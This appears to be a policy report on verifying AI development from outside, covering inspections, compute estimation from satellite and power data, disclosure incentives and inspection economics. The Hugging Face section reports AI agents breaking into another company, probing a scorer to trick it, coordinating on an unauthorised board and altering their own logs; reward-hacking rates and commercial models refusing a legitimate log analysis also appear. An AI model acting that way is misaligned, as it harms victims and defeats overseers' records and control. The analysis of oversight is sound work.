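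False alarms would be another difficulty. Suppose the network checks 2,000 clusters once a week and each check has only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. That would produce about 104 false alarms a year (2,000 × 52 × 0.001). If most of them were in the US and China, they would use up the 20 inspections a year that the draft treaty allows in each country, even if nobody was cheating. A better rule would have an alarm trigger a request for records within a day or two, and an inspection only if the answer was late or didn't make sense.

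The staff who judged those answers would be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Why AI is harder to inspect

Inspectors can watch a chemical shell being destroyed and cross it off a list, but they can't do the same with an AI model because its owner may have copied it. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 2.8 terabytes at eight bits each, which fits on a portable drive. The draft treaty lets officials inspect people leaving a suspected site, but someone could send a copy over the internet before they arrive. Daley concludes that governments get information but no warning if a system detects a banned training run only after someone has copied the model.

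The hardware's many legitimate uses also make inspection harder. Sarin has essentially no civilian use, but the same chips can train both a medical model and a hacking model. Daley points out that one cluster may serve businesses, intelligence agencies and the military. To check whether a cluster ran a banned training job, an inspector may need data on its network traffic and the usage of each chip. The inspector could also learn from this data how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis.

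AI tools can help inspectors find cheating in a small amount of data, but they can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when a state handed it over. Daley describes a vicious circle in which states that fear spying share less, their rivals become less sure of their compliance, and politicians in the rival states then demand more access. Something similar happened in Iraq with human inspectors and radio receivers instead of AI tools.

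Past arms control treaties give some reason to think that the US and China could agree on strict inspections if they wanted to. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly they verify compliance. The top three were all nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, led by START I at 58.69. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has many more members and covers a technology with many civilian uses, scored 18.82. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but the gap is large. The researchers attribute the strong treaties to two rivals having equal reasons to demand access from each other, though they expect deep access to AI systems to be much harder to obtain.

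### How far the remedies have come

The most promising way to prevent inspectors from spying is to let them check one fact without seeing anything else. For example, a chip might prove that a training run stayed below the limit without revealing the data or code. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promises. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work across a whole treaty against a hostile government.

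Remote monitoring of chips isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues think the owners of today's chips could probably evade it. Until the technology improves, their draft relies on inspectors at the data centres and on simpler measures such as tamper-proof cameras, rerunning a sample of declared jobs to check that the results match, and slow network cables. Slow cables would make it hard to train a large model but still let a data centre serve customers, because training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. Researchers are already looking for ways to train with less communication, which could make this measure less effective.

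If inspectors can't establish what a cluster is doing, the draft requires its owner to switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. This is the best answer to a partial refusal, because the owner can keep its secrets, but only while the hardware is off. It also suits military data centres, where full access is least likely. It doesn't work if the owner refuses to let anyone confirm that the cluster is off.

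Daley recommends that governments and companies test these tools together before they negotiate a treaty. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. An AI version could start with one data centre in each country and a team that tries both to cheat and to steal secrets. The most useful results would be how large a training run the team could hide and how much the inspectors learned that they weren't supposed to know.

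## Evidence gathered from outside a closed developer or state

Governments have long monitored each other's weapons programmes from a distance, using satellites, radar and other remote tools known in arms control treaties as national technical means. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the US and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's tools or deliberately hide things from them. No treaty sets such rules for AI, so a developer or state that refuses inspection is free to conceal whatever it can.

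The data centres that train frontier models are large, hot and expensive, and thousands of people build and run them. Outsiders therefore have several kinds of evidence, although satellite images cannot show a model's weights.

### Satellite images

The research group Epoch AI relies largely on commercial satellite images to build its published database of AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the combination of outdoor or rooftop cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation distinguishes these buildings from warehouses and factories. Dated images also show when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs.

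Outside analysts have to infer whether a building is operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, where analysts looked for the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above one building's cooling towers but none above those of a second building, which still had a crane over it. They counted the second building as operational in May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. The inference is reasonable, but fans can also turn in a half-empty building.

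The main source of error is misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated a power figure of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too high for its size, because its analysts had mistaken one type of cooling system for another. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

A developer or state that refuses inspection could copy Amazon's design or spread its chips over many small sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that anyone breaking a ban on large training runs would link smaller data centres together. They therefore recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Baker and colleagues also treat satellite images as a supplement to their six main layers of verification.

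National intelligence is one of those six layers. Agencies can intercept communications, break into networks and recruit insiders, and a government may be able to do all this without anyone's cooperation. But other countries can't easily check the results.

### From power to computing capacity

A data centre's cooling equipment limits how much electricity its computers can use, because nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, estimates each one's capacity from its size and fans, and calculates

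IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electricity available to the computing hardware and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit stated. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It tuned the model on some of the cases it uses to measure accuracy, so the error at an unfamiliar site could be larger.

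The next step is to convert power into chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, at about 946 megawatts in November. Analysts usually express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. If each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, the site has

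946,000 kW / 1.4 kW ≈ 676,000 H100-equivalents.

Suppose each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site could perform

676,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁷ operations.

That is about 20 times the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. But 1.4 kilowatts is too high for this site, which uses newer Nvidia chips that do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site has 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kilowatts each. The figure is about 1.2 kilowatts for the older site in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and 2.1 for Huawei's Horinger site. An outsider who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong chips could therefore misjudge a site's computing capacity by a factor of more than two.

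The speed is also debatable because the calculation assumes 16-bit numbers. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. The table shows results for different values of these inputs. The rates of use and the one-third share are illustrative assumptions.

| Assumptions for 90 days at Colossus 2 | Operations |
|---|---|
| 676,000 H100-equivalents, 16-bit speed, 40% use | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
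| 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, 16-bit speed, 40% use | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, 8-bit speed, 40% use | 6.8 × 10²⁷ |
| As the row above, but capacity 1.4 times lower, 30% use, and a third of the site | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| As the third row, but capacity 1.4 times higher and 50% use | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |

The highest result is ten times the lowest, and all of them measure what the site could do. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor share Colossus 2, and they could use it to train one very large model, train dozens of small ones or answer customers' questions. Such sites typically use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch AI. At the third row's rate, the whole site would pass the FRONTIER threshold in about 32 hours. An outsider can therefore show that the site's users could pass the threshold, but not that they have.

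Computing capacity also doesn't indicate whether a model is safe. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack can take as much computing power to train as one that helps. An estimate of capacity is most useful for ruling out training runs that need more computing power than the developer has, but the outsider must be sure that the developer has no chips beyond those counted.

### Chip sales and customs records

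Sales records measure money and shipments, so analysts must infer who owns the chips. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. To estimate chip ownership, Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides that revenue between customers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against the customers' capital spending. If the analysts misjudge one customer's share, the estimates for individual companies will be wrong, although the world total can still be right.

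That total passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. As of 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that the sites in its database held 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so more than half of the capacity is probably at sites the database doesn't include. The database mostly leaves out small and older sites, so most of the owners aren't hiding anything, but a secret project would be hard to distinguish from the other missing sites.

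Customs records can reveal chips that cross a border, unless the exporter mislabels them or sends them through a third country. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating where servers would end up. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide to be of much use for enforcing a limit. Customs records also miss finished chips made domestically, such as Huawei's at Horinger.

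Renting chips is an even simpler way to hide, because sales records show who owns them but not who uses them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without "know your customer" rules, which would make cloud companies identify who rents their chips.

### Published documents

A document doesn't prove that its claims are true, and how far to trust it depends partly on what the author would lose by lying. Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX filed a prospectus that listed the chips and power at Colossus 2, and investors can sue over false statements in such a filing. The 946-megawatt estimate relies heavily on this prospectus, which implies about 830 megawatts for the servers. Epoch AI's standard allowance for other computing equipment raises that to 946. The visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts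 and the gas turbines about 900, so the physical evidence roughly confirms the company's account.

Outsiders have no such starting point when a developer publishes nothing. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no indication of what hardware was used for at least 40% of leading models. DeepSeek has reportedly trained models on Huawei chips, but it hasn't said so in its technical reports.

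Local permits are harder to avoid because backup diesel generators pollute the air and normally need approval in the US. But permits describe plans, which change, and some governments don't put them online. At the largest sites, backup generators increasingly cover only part of the computers' power needs, so an analyst who relies on generator capacity could underestimate how much power the site uses.

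### Staff and whistleblowers

Employees can say what the developer trained, what its tests found and who knew about the results. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs taken inside it. The newspaper had nuclear scientists check his account before publishing it. He had seen plutonium being produced, but the newspaper inferred its estimate of 100 to 200 warheads from how much he said the plant made. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

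Whistleblowers may misunderstand what they saw, know only one part of a project or hold a grudge. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start now, but say how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A closed developer or state can therefore hide a project by giving it a small, well-paid team and telling each person as little as possible.

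Developers can also use financial penalties to discourage employees from speaking out. Under exit agreements that OpenAI used until 2024, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after *Vox* reported them. California's SB 53 now protects frontier developers' safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, but employees in a country that treats such reports as betraying state secrets would also need protection from the government.

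Leaked material needs the same scrutiny as witness testimony. When a transcript of remarks attributed to DeepSeek's founder appeared, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compared its main technical claims with public disclosures, technical papers and supply-chain data. Checking individual claims is better than accepting or rejecting the whole transcript, because authentic remarks can still be exaggerated.

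### How the UN investigated North Korea from abroad

In March 2013 the UN Human Rights Council set up a commission of inquiry, chaired by the retired Australian judge Michael Kirby, to investigate abuses in North Korea. North Korea refused to let the commission in, so the commission held public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, where more than 80 witnesses and experts testified. It also conducted more than 240 confidential interviews, many with people who feared reprisals against relatives still in the country.

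The commission assessed whether each witness was credible and compared the accounts with one another and with other evidence, including satellite images of prison camps that North Korea said did not exist. It also invited North Korea to take part in the hearings and sent it the findings for comment before publication.

The UN commission of inquiry on North Korea used "reasonable grounds" as its standard of proof. It accepted that something had happened if a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, would lead a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person to believe it. This standard is lower than a criminal court's, but it was enough for the commission to conclude in February 2014 that North Korea had committed crimes against humanity and to call for a prosecution.

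The witnesses weren't a representative sample. Most came from provinces near the Chinese border, and all had left the country, so their knowledge dated from before their escape. In 2015 one of the best-known witnesses, Shin Dong-hyuk, admitted that parts of his life story were wrong. North Korea claimed this discredited the whole report. Kirby replied that the findings didn't depend on one man, a good answer because the commission had so many other accounts.

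An inquiry into a closed AI developer could use the same method with former employees, though they too may be unusually critical of the organisation and have outdated knowledge. The inquiry should publish its standard of proof and let the developer respond. Reasonable grounds to believe an allegation would justify demanding an inspection, but would be a poor basis for sabotaging a data centre.

### What Hugging Face could learn from its own logs

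A developer can't withhold evidence that its AI agents leave on somebody else's computers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July 2026. By 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified the agents as its own, Hugging Face had analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the intrusion and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models but was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data.

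Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight. Commercial models refused to analyse the log because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, a problem other outsiders should prepare for. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

Forlini (2026) gives the dates on OpenAI's side in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the police might have traced the attack through accounts and rented servers, but Hugging Face's log alone might never have revealed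 which model was responsible.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company used only internally was mainly responsible for the incident. Outsiders had no copy to compare with the traces.

Identifying the agents' motive also required internal records. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents had been looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood, who later spent six days at OpenAI, concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Either motive could explain the agents' interest in Hugging Face's files. The internal records also showed that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

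Hugging Face's log is still valuable even though OpenAI has opened some of its records, because the agents tried to alter the logs of their own actions. Investigators can compare the two sets of records to see whether events are missing from either. Some questions remain open because OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's review to 7–13 July and, as Forlini pointed out, didn't publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, there would have been no victim with a separate log.

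### When two sources count as one

Sources corroborate each other only if they could have been wrong for different reasons. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has a secret data centre, which is odds of 1 to 9. The investigator then receives a report that is four times as likely to appear if the data centre exists as if it doesn't. The odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. A second, independent report of the same quality raises them to 16 to 9, or 64%. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability stays at 31%.

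Before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence treated claims that came mostly from one source as if several had confirmed them. Colin Powell told the Security Council that four sources had described mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq. An official American commission found in 2005 that nearly all the information had come from one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. American intelligence had labelled another of the four a fabricator before Powell's speech.

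Estimates can also share an error when one is used to produce another. When Epoch AI doesn't know what chips a data centre contains, it infers them from its own estimates of who bought which chips. A mistake about a company's purchases could therefore affect both its data centre figures and its sales figures, so the first can't fully confirm the second. The evidence from OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is stronger because Epoch AI's six estimates of the power per building, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models, were all between 139 and 190 megawatts.

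Investigators should be especially careful when several sources all find nothing, because satellite analysts, journalists and permit databases are all more likely to miss small sites. Epoch AI also generally leaves out sites planned for less than about 100 megawatts. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a site just below that size could pass the FRONTIER threshold in less than two weeks.

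## Why developers and governments take part or refuse

Developers sometimes refuse evaluation because they have something to hide, but a developer with a safe model may also refuse, and some developers accept evaluation for reasons that have little to do with safety. How much a refusal reveals depends on what the refusing party stood to gain or lose.

### What they gain and lose

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives the industry's view of the benefits of outside evaluation in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outside evaluators can confirm that a developer's tests support its safety claims, try methods its own staff didn't choose, and supply expertise it lacks. When they repeat a test, they often find subtle problems, such as a scoring error or a result that changes when the prompt is slightly altered. Developers would rather learn about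 these problems before release than have an attacker find them later.

Evaluation can also help developers sell their models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that customers, investors and insurers need a reliable way to check that promised safeguards exist. A hospital might pay more for a model that a credible auditor has examined. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR, which would benefit from more audits. The argument still has a precedent in financial audits, which companies have long used to reassure investors.

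Developers also have political motives for taking part. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw the sharing of models with the American and British institutes as part of an effort to hold off strict rules. That explanation fits 2025 better than late 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive himself proposed compulsory testing. But a developer that already hosts evaluators would find such a law cheaper to comply with than its competitors would, and it can encourage legislators to copy its existing arrangements.

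A developer may refuse because evaluation takes time and computing power that it could spend on its next release. The Frontier Model Forum says that fully repeating a developer's tests may require secrets or infrastructure that the developer can't share securely. There are few qualified evaluators and no common technical standards, so a developer may worry that a poor test will make its model look worse than it is.

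Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to restrict an evaluation than to refuse one. As Brundage and colleagues point out, companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. A developer could let evaluators read its most valuable code on site without letting them take a copy.

Legal liability can give developers a reason to refuse evaluation. A victim's lawyers may later obtain an evaluator's report and use it to prove that the developer knew about a danger. A developer that never tested for the danger may be in a stronger position in court than one that found it and released the model anyway, although a court could also find that failing to test was negligent. Lawyers may therefore advise a company to avoid the most useful tests.

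A government may admit inspectors because it wants to inspect a rival in return, or because its companies need foreign investors, as Chinese companies did when Beijing opened their audit files. A government may refuse because a data centre is also used for military work, or because the government wants to repair its own systems before other countries learn what a new model can do. Neither reason for refusing implies that the model breaks any rule.

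### Evaluators who need the next invitation

METR and Redwood admitted that, while writing their Hugging Face report, they had worried about discouraging future invitations. Refusing payment wouldn't remove that worry, because access is usually harder to get than money.

The problem can arise even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer can choose between five evaluators who differ in how strictly they interpret doubtful results. It has a reason to invite the most lenient one back. That evaluator then gains experience, staff and a reputation for knowing frontier models, while the strict ones can test only public products. The published reports become more favourable without anyone altering them.

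Outsiders would struggle to notice this, because they rarely see the terms of the contracts, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, suggests that changing auditors' incentives can make their reports more accurate. Factories there had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

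Repeat measurements and random assignment are harder to use for supervising AI evaluators. A second team can measure the same chimney, but two competent teams can reasonably disagree about whether a model is hiding a capability. Random assignment also needs more than a handful of qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Standard terms look like the best place to start because they would stop a developer from offering access only to evaluators who give up control over publication.

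### Why silence should give a developer away

A well-known result in economics suggests that developers should want to disclose even unflattering facts. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who knows how many apples, from zero to 100, are in a closed box. He can say nothing or make a true statement such as "there are at least three apples", but he can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his word.

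If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said so. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer assumes the worst that fits the statement, so the seller does best by telling the whole truth. Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

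The same reasoning works with several sellers. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and customers know the range but not who has which score. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 publish their scores. The remaining three average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The remaining two average 30, so the developer with 40 also publishes, and only the developer with 20 has nothing to gain by publishing.

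This depends on disclosure costing nothing. Suppose there are many developers whose scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that disclosing costs each one the equivalent of *c* points. If everyone below some score *x* stays silent, customers assume that a silent developer has a score of *x*/2. A developer at exactly *x* gains nothing either way, so

x − c = x/2, which gives x = 2c.

If disclosure does a developer 20 points of harm, every developer scoring below 40 stays silent, and customers can't tell the mediocre ones from the terrible ones. If the harm exceeds 50 points, no developer discloses anything. A developer that fears disclosure will expose its secrets or delay its release may therefore stay silent even though its record is fairly good.

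The claims must also be easy to check. Grossman contrasts a doctor who names his medical school with one who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", a claim too vague to verify. A developer's statement that its model is safe is more like the second doctor's claim. A score on a particular test is easier to check, but outsiders still need access to the version the developer tested.

Grossman's seller also knows the quality of the product. AI developers often don't, because they haven't run the right test or because the model recognised the test and behaved differently. Customers can't conclude the worst from a developer's silence if the developer may never have checked.

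Customers may draw the correct conclusion from a developer's silence and still buy its model. The apple buyer loses money if the box is empty, but a company that buys a model to write software is unlikely to be the victim if the model helps someone attack a power station. The company may therefore care very little whether the model can do this, and the developer could stay silent about it without losing sales, even if every customer noticed.

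Grossman also considers products whose quality buyers can't check. The seller can instead promise to pay if the product breaks down, and buyers are suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could promise to pay for damage its agents cause. Such a promise might work for a traceable incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would fail for a disaster that cost more than the developer could pay. It would also be a poor guide to quality where users share the blame, because Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality.

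### Who answered the AI Safety Index survey

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a small test of the theory. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. For the July edition, its staff collected evidence on nine AI companies and emailed each a survey of about 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. The companies had about six weeks to reply and could skip any question, but the institute told them it would publish their answers in full. Seven outside experts then graded the companies.

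Five companies replied. The table gives each company's overall score (4.0 is an A), its grade for current harms, and its position on the EU's code of practice. The current harms grade depends mainly on benchmark results and public records.

| Company | Answered? | Overall score | Current harms | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | B- | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | Signed |
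| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | Signed |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D- | Declined |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | C- | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | C- | No public position |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | D- | No public position |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | Signed |

The four companies that didn't answer have the four lowest scores, as Grossman would predict. If answering were unrelated to the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. But answering itself affects the scores, because it is one of the index's 37 indicators and the answers give the graders evidence they wouldn't otherwise have. Z.ai also scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba.

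The current-harms grades are a better check because they depend less on what companies choose to say. Alibaba did better than Meta on these grades, and DeepSeek did as well as Meta, although of the three only Meta answered the survey. xAI and Mistral still came last. The evidence that the worst companies stay silent is therefore much weaker than it looks from the overall ranking.

Independent tests suggest that a company's willingness to answer questions is a poor guide to how any one of its models will behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises results from Gray Swan, an AI safety company, on reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. xAI's Grok 4.7 did this in 50.9% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, even though Google DeepMind had answered the survey and xAI hadn't. OpenAI and Anthropic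 models took the top seven places. On another test, which measured resistance to hidden malicious instructions, Google's Gemini 4 models did best.

The theory also predicts that only the very worst company stays silent, but here four out of nine did. They can't have expected nobody to notice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named all four. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* quoted Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complaining that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times". The most likely explanation is that being named in the press harms a company less than answering would.

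Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, and some of the indicators fit closed models better. But Z.ai also publishes weights, and it answered. A question about whether employees can report a danger without losing their jobs applies equally to developers of open and closed models.

Participation also changes over time. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of eight companies took part in the previous edition. Five of those eight also took part this time, but Meta joined and xAI dropped out. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Their survey decisions may have contributed to these changes, but Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework.

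A company may refuse one request and accept another, so a refusal has to be judged partly by who asked and what they could do with the answer. Meta declined to sign the EU's code but answered the survey, while Mistral signed the code but did not answer the survey. Meta had said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, whereas answering a survey creates no legal obligations. Mistral, a French company, has more reason to stay on good terms with the Commission than with an American nonprofit.

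### How often inspectors need to visit

A survey is voluntary, but a government can make both violations and refusals expensive. A simple inspection game shows how expensive they need to be. Suppose a developer gains *b* by breaking a rule, for example by skipping a costly safeguard. Inspectors come with probability *p*. If they come, they detect the violation with probability *d*, and the developer pays a penalty *F*. It keeps the gain either way. Its expected profit from breaking the rule is

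b − p × d × F.

Obeying the rule brings zero, so breaking it stops being profitable when

p ≥ b / (d × F).

If the violation is worth $100 million, an inspection has a 50% chance of detecting it and the penalty is $1 billion, the probability of inspection, *p*, must be at least 100 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2. Inspecting one developer in five, chosen at random, would be enough.

The depth of access matters as much as the size of the fine. If inspectors can see so little that *d* falls to 0.1, they have to inspect every developer. If *d* is any lower, no number of visits will deter the violation, so the government has to raise the fine or get better access.

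Inspectors also need to keep visiting when few developers are cheating. Suppose a visit costs $2 million and has a 50% chance of catching a violation if there is one, and that catching a violation is worth $200 million to the public. If inspectors judge each visit by its expected benefit, they will go only when more than 2% of developers are breaking the rule, since 0.02 × 0.5 × $200 million = $2 million. Once violations fall below that level, the visits stop and cheating becomes profitable again. A law should therefore fix a minimum inspection rate in advance, so that officials don't stop inspecting to save money after a year with few violations.

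### When it pays to refuse

So far the developer has had to let the inspectors in. Now suppose it can refuse and pay a penalty *R* instead. A violator who admits the inspectors expects to pay *d* × *F*, so once they arrive it prefers to refuse if

R < d × F.

In the example, *d* × *F* is $500 million. If refusing costs only $200 million, the violator refuses. Only that smaller penalty then deters the original violation, so the necessary inspection rate rises from 20% to $100 million / $200 million, or 50%. If refusing costs less than the $100 million gained from the violation, breaking the rule is profitable even when inspectors come every time.

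The AI Act handles this fairly well on paper, because the maximum fine is the same for denying access as for breaking the main rules. If the Commission imposed the maximum in both cases, *R* would equal *F*. A violator would then do better to let inspectors in, because *d* × *F* would be less than *R* unless they were certain to find the violation. EU competition law is weaker because it caps fines for obstructing an inspection at 1% of turnover and fines for running a cartel at 10%. At those maximums, a cartel member would do better to obstruct whenever inspectors have more than a 10% chance of finding the evidence.

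But the actual fines may differ even though the maximums are equal. In 2008 the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million, far below the legal maximum, over a broken seal on a room where inspectors were keeping documents. If the Commission treats a refusal to open a model as a similar procedural offence and reserves its largest fines for proven dangers, *R* could easily fall below *d* × *F*.

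Fines are also only part of what a violator fears. Evidence from an evaluation could lead to private lawsuits or force the developer to withdraw the model. Suppose that in the same example the lawsuits would cost $500 million and a withdrawal $2 billion. Admitting the inspectors now has an expected cost of

0.5 × ($1 billion + $0.5 billion + $2 billion) = $1.75 billion.

Even at the maximum fine, refusing costs $1 billion, which is less than admitting the inspectors would cost, so the violator refuses. The Commission can change this by making withdrawal a likely response to refusal. If it ordered a withdrawal in half of these cases, refusing would cost an expected $1 billion + 0.5 × $2 billion = $2 billion, and admitting the inspectors would again be cheaper.

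Another remedy is to bar the use of inspection findings in private lawsuits. Admitting inspectors would then carry less legal risk, but people the model has harmed would lose evidence for their claims. A credible threat of withdrawal is fairer because the burden falls on the party that refuses inspection.

### What a refusal proves

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 20 are hiding a serious problem. Of those 20, 16 (80%) refuse evaluation, and of the 80 with nothing serious to hide, 32 (40%) also refuse. Since 16 of the 48 refusers have a serious problem, learning that a developer has refused raises the probability of a serious problem from 20% to 33%.

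Now suppose that only 5% of the other 80 developers refuse, which is four. There are then 20 refusers, and 16 of them have a serious problem, so the probability that a refuser has one is 80%. The developers with a problem behaved the same way in both cases, so refusal became stronger evidence because fewer of the others refused. All of these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

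Evaluators can influence this. An honest developer that admits inspectors still bears a cost *C*, which includes staff time, the risk to its secrets and the chance that inspectors blame it wrongly. If it is weighing only money, it refuses when *C* is greater than *R*. There are three possible outcomes when *C* is less than *d* × *F*:

- If *R* is below *C*, everyone refuses, and a refusal reveals nothing.
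- If *R* is between *C* and *d* × *F*, only violators refuse, and a refusal gives them away.
- If *R* is above *d* × *F*, everyone admits the inspectors.

Real developers won't divide so neatly, because they estimate what they stand to lose differently. But an evaluator can lower *C* by working at the developer's site, paying for the computing time and agreeing in advance what it won't copy, which gives honest developers fewer reasons to refuse. The evaluator should publish the terms it offered, because refusing generous terms is much stronger evidence than refusing careless ones.

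A refusal is almost no evidence about the developer if its home government required it. If Washington had barred every American developer from sharing models with Britain, safe and unsafe developers would both have refused, and the probability would have stayed at 20%. Refusals by governments can also be misleading. Iraq, for example, obstructed inspectors for years after it had destroyed its stockpiles.

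By the same reasoning, an unanswered survey is weak evidence, since many companies ignore surveys for ordinary reasons. xAI's silence is slightly stronger evidence than Mistral's because xAI had answered before and knew what the work involved. But a change in staff or priorities could explain its silence just as well as a new problem could.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision it will support. If one in three developers that refuse access has a serious hidden problem, a refusal is a good reason for a hospital to buy another model or for a regulator to order an inspection. Punishing a developer for such a problem would need more evidence, since two in three that refuse don't have one. A regulator can still punish the refusal itself if the law required access.

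### The penalty for taking part

Developers that cooperate give their critics more information. In the AI Safety Index survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and the Future of Life Institute printed this beside the company's name. The corresponding entries for xAI and Mistral read "No information found". A reader may think OpenAI is the worst of the three, though the other two may have no such requirement either.

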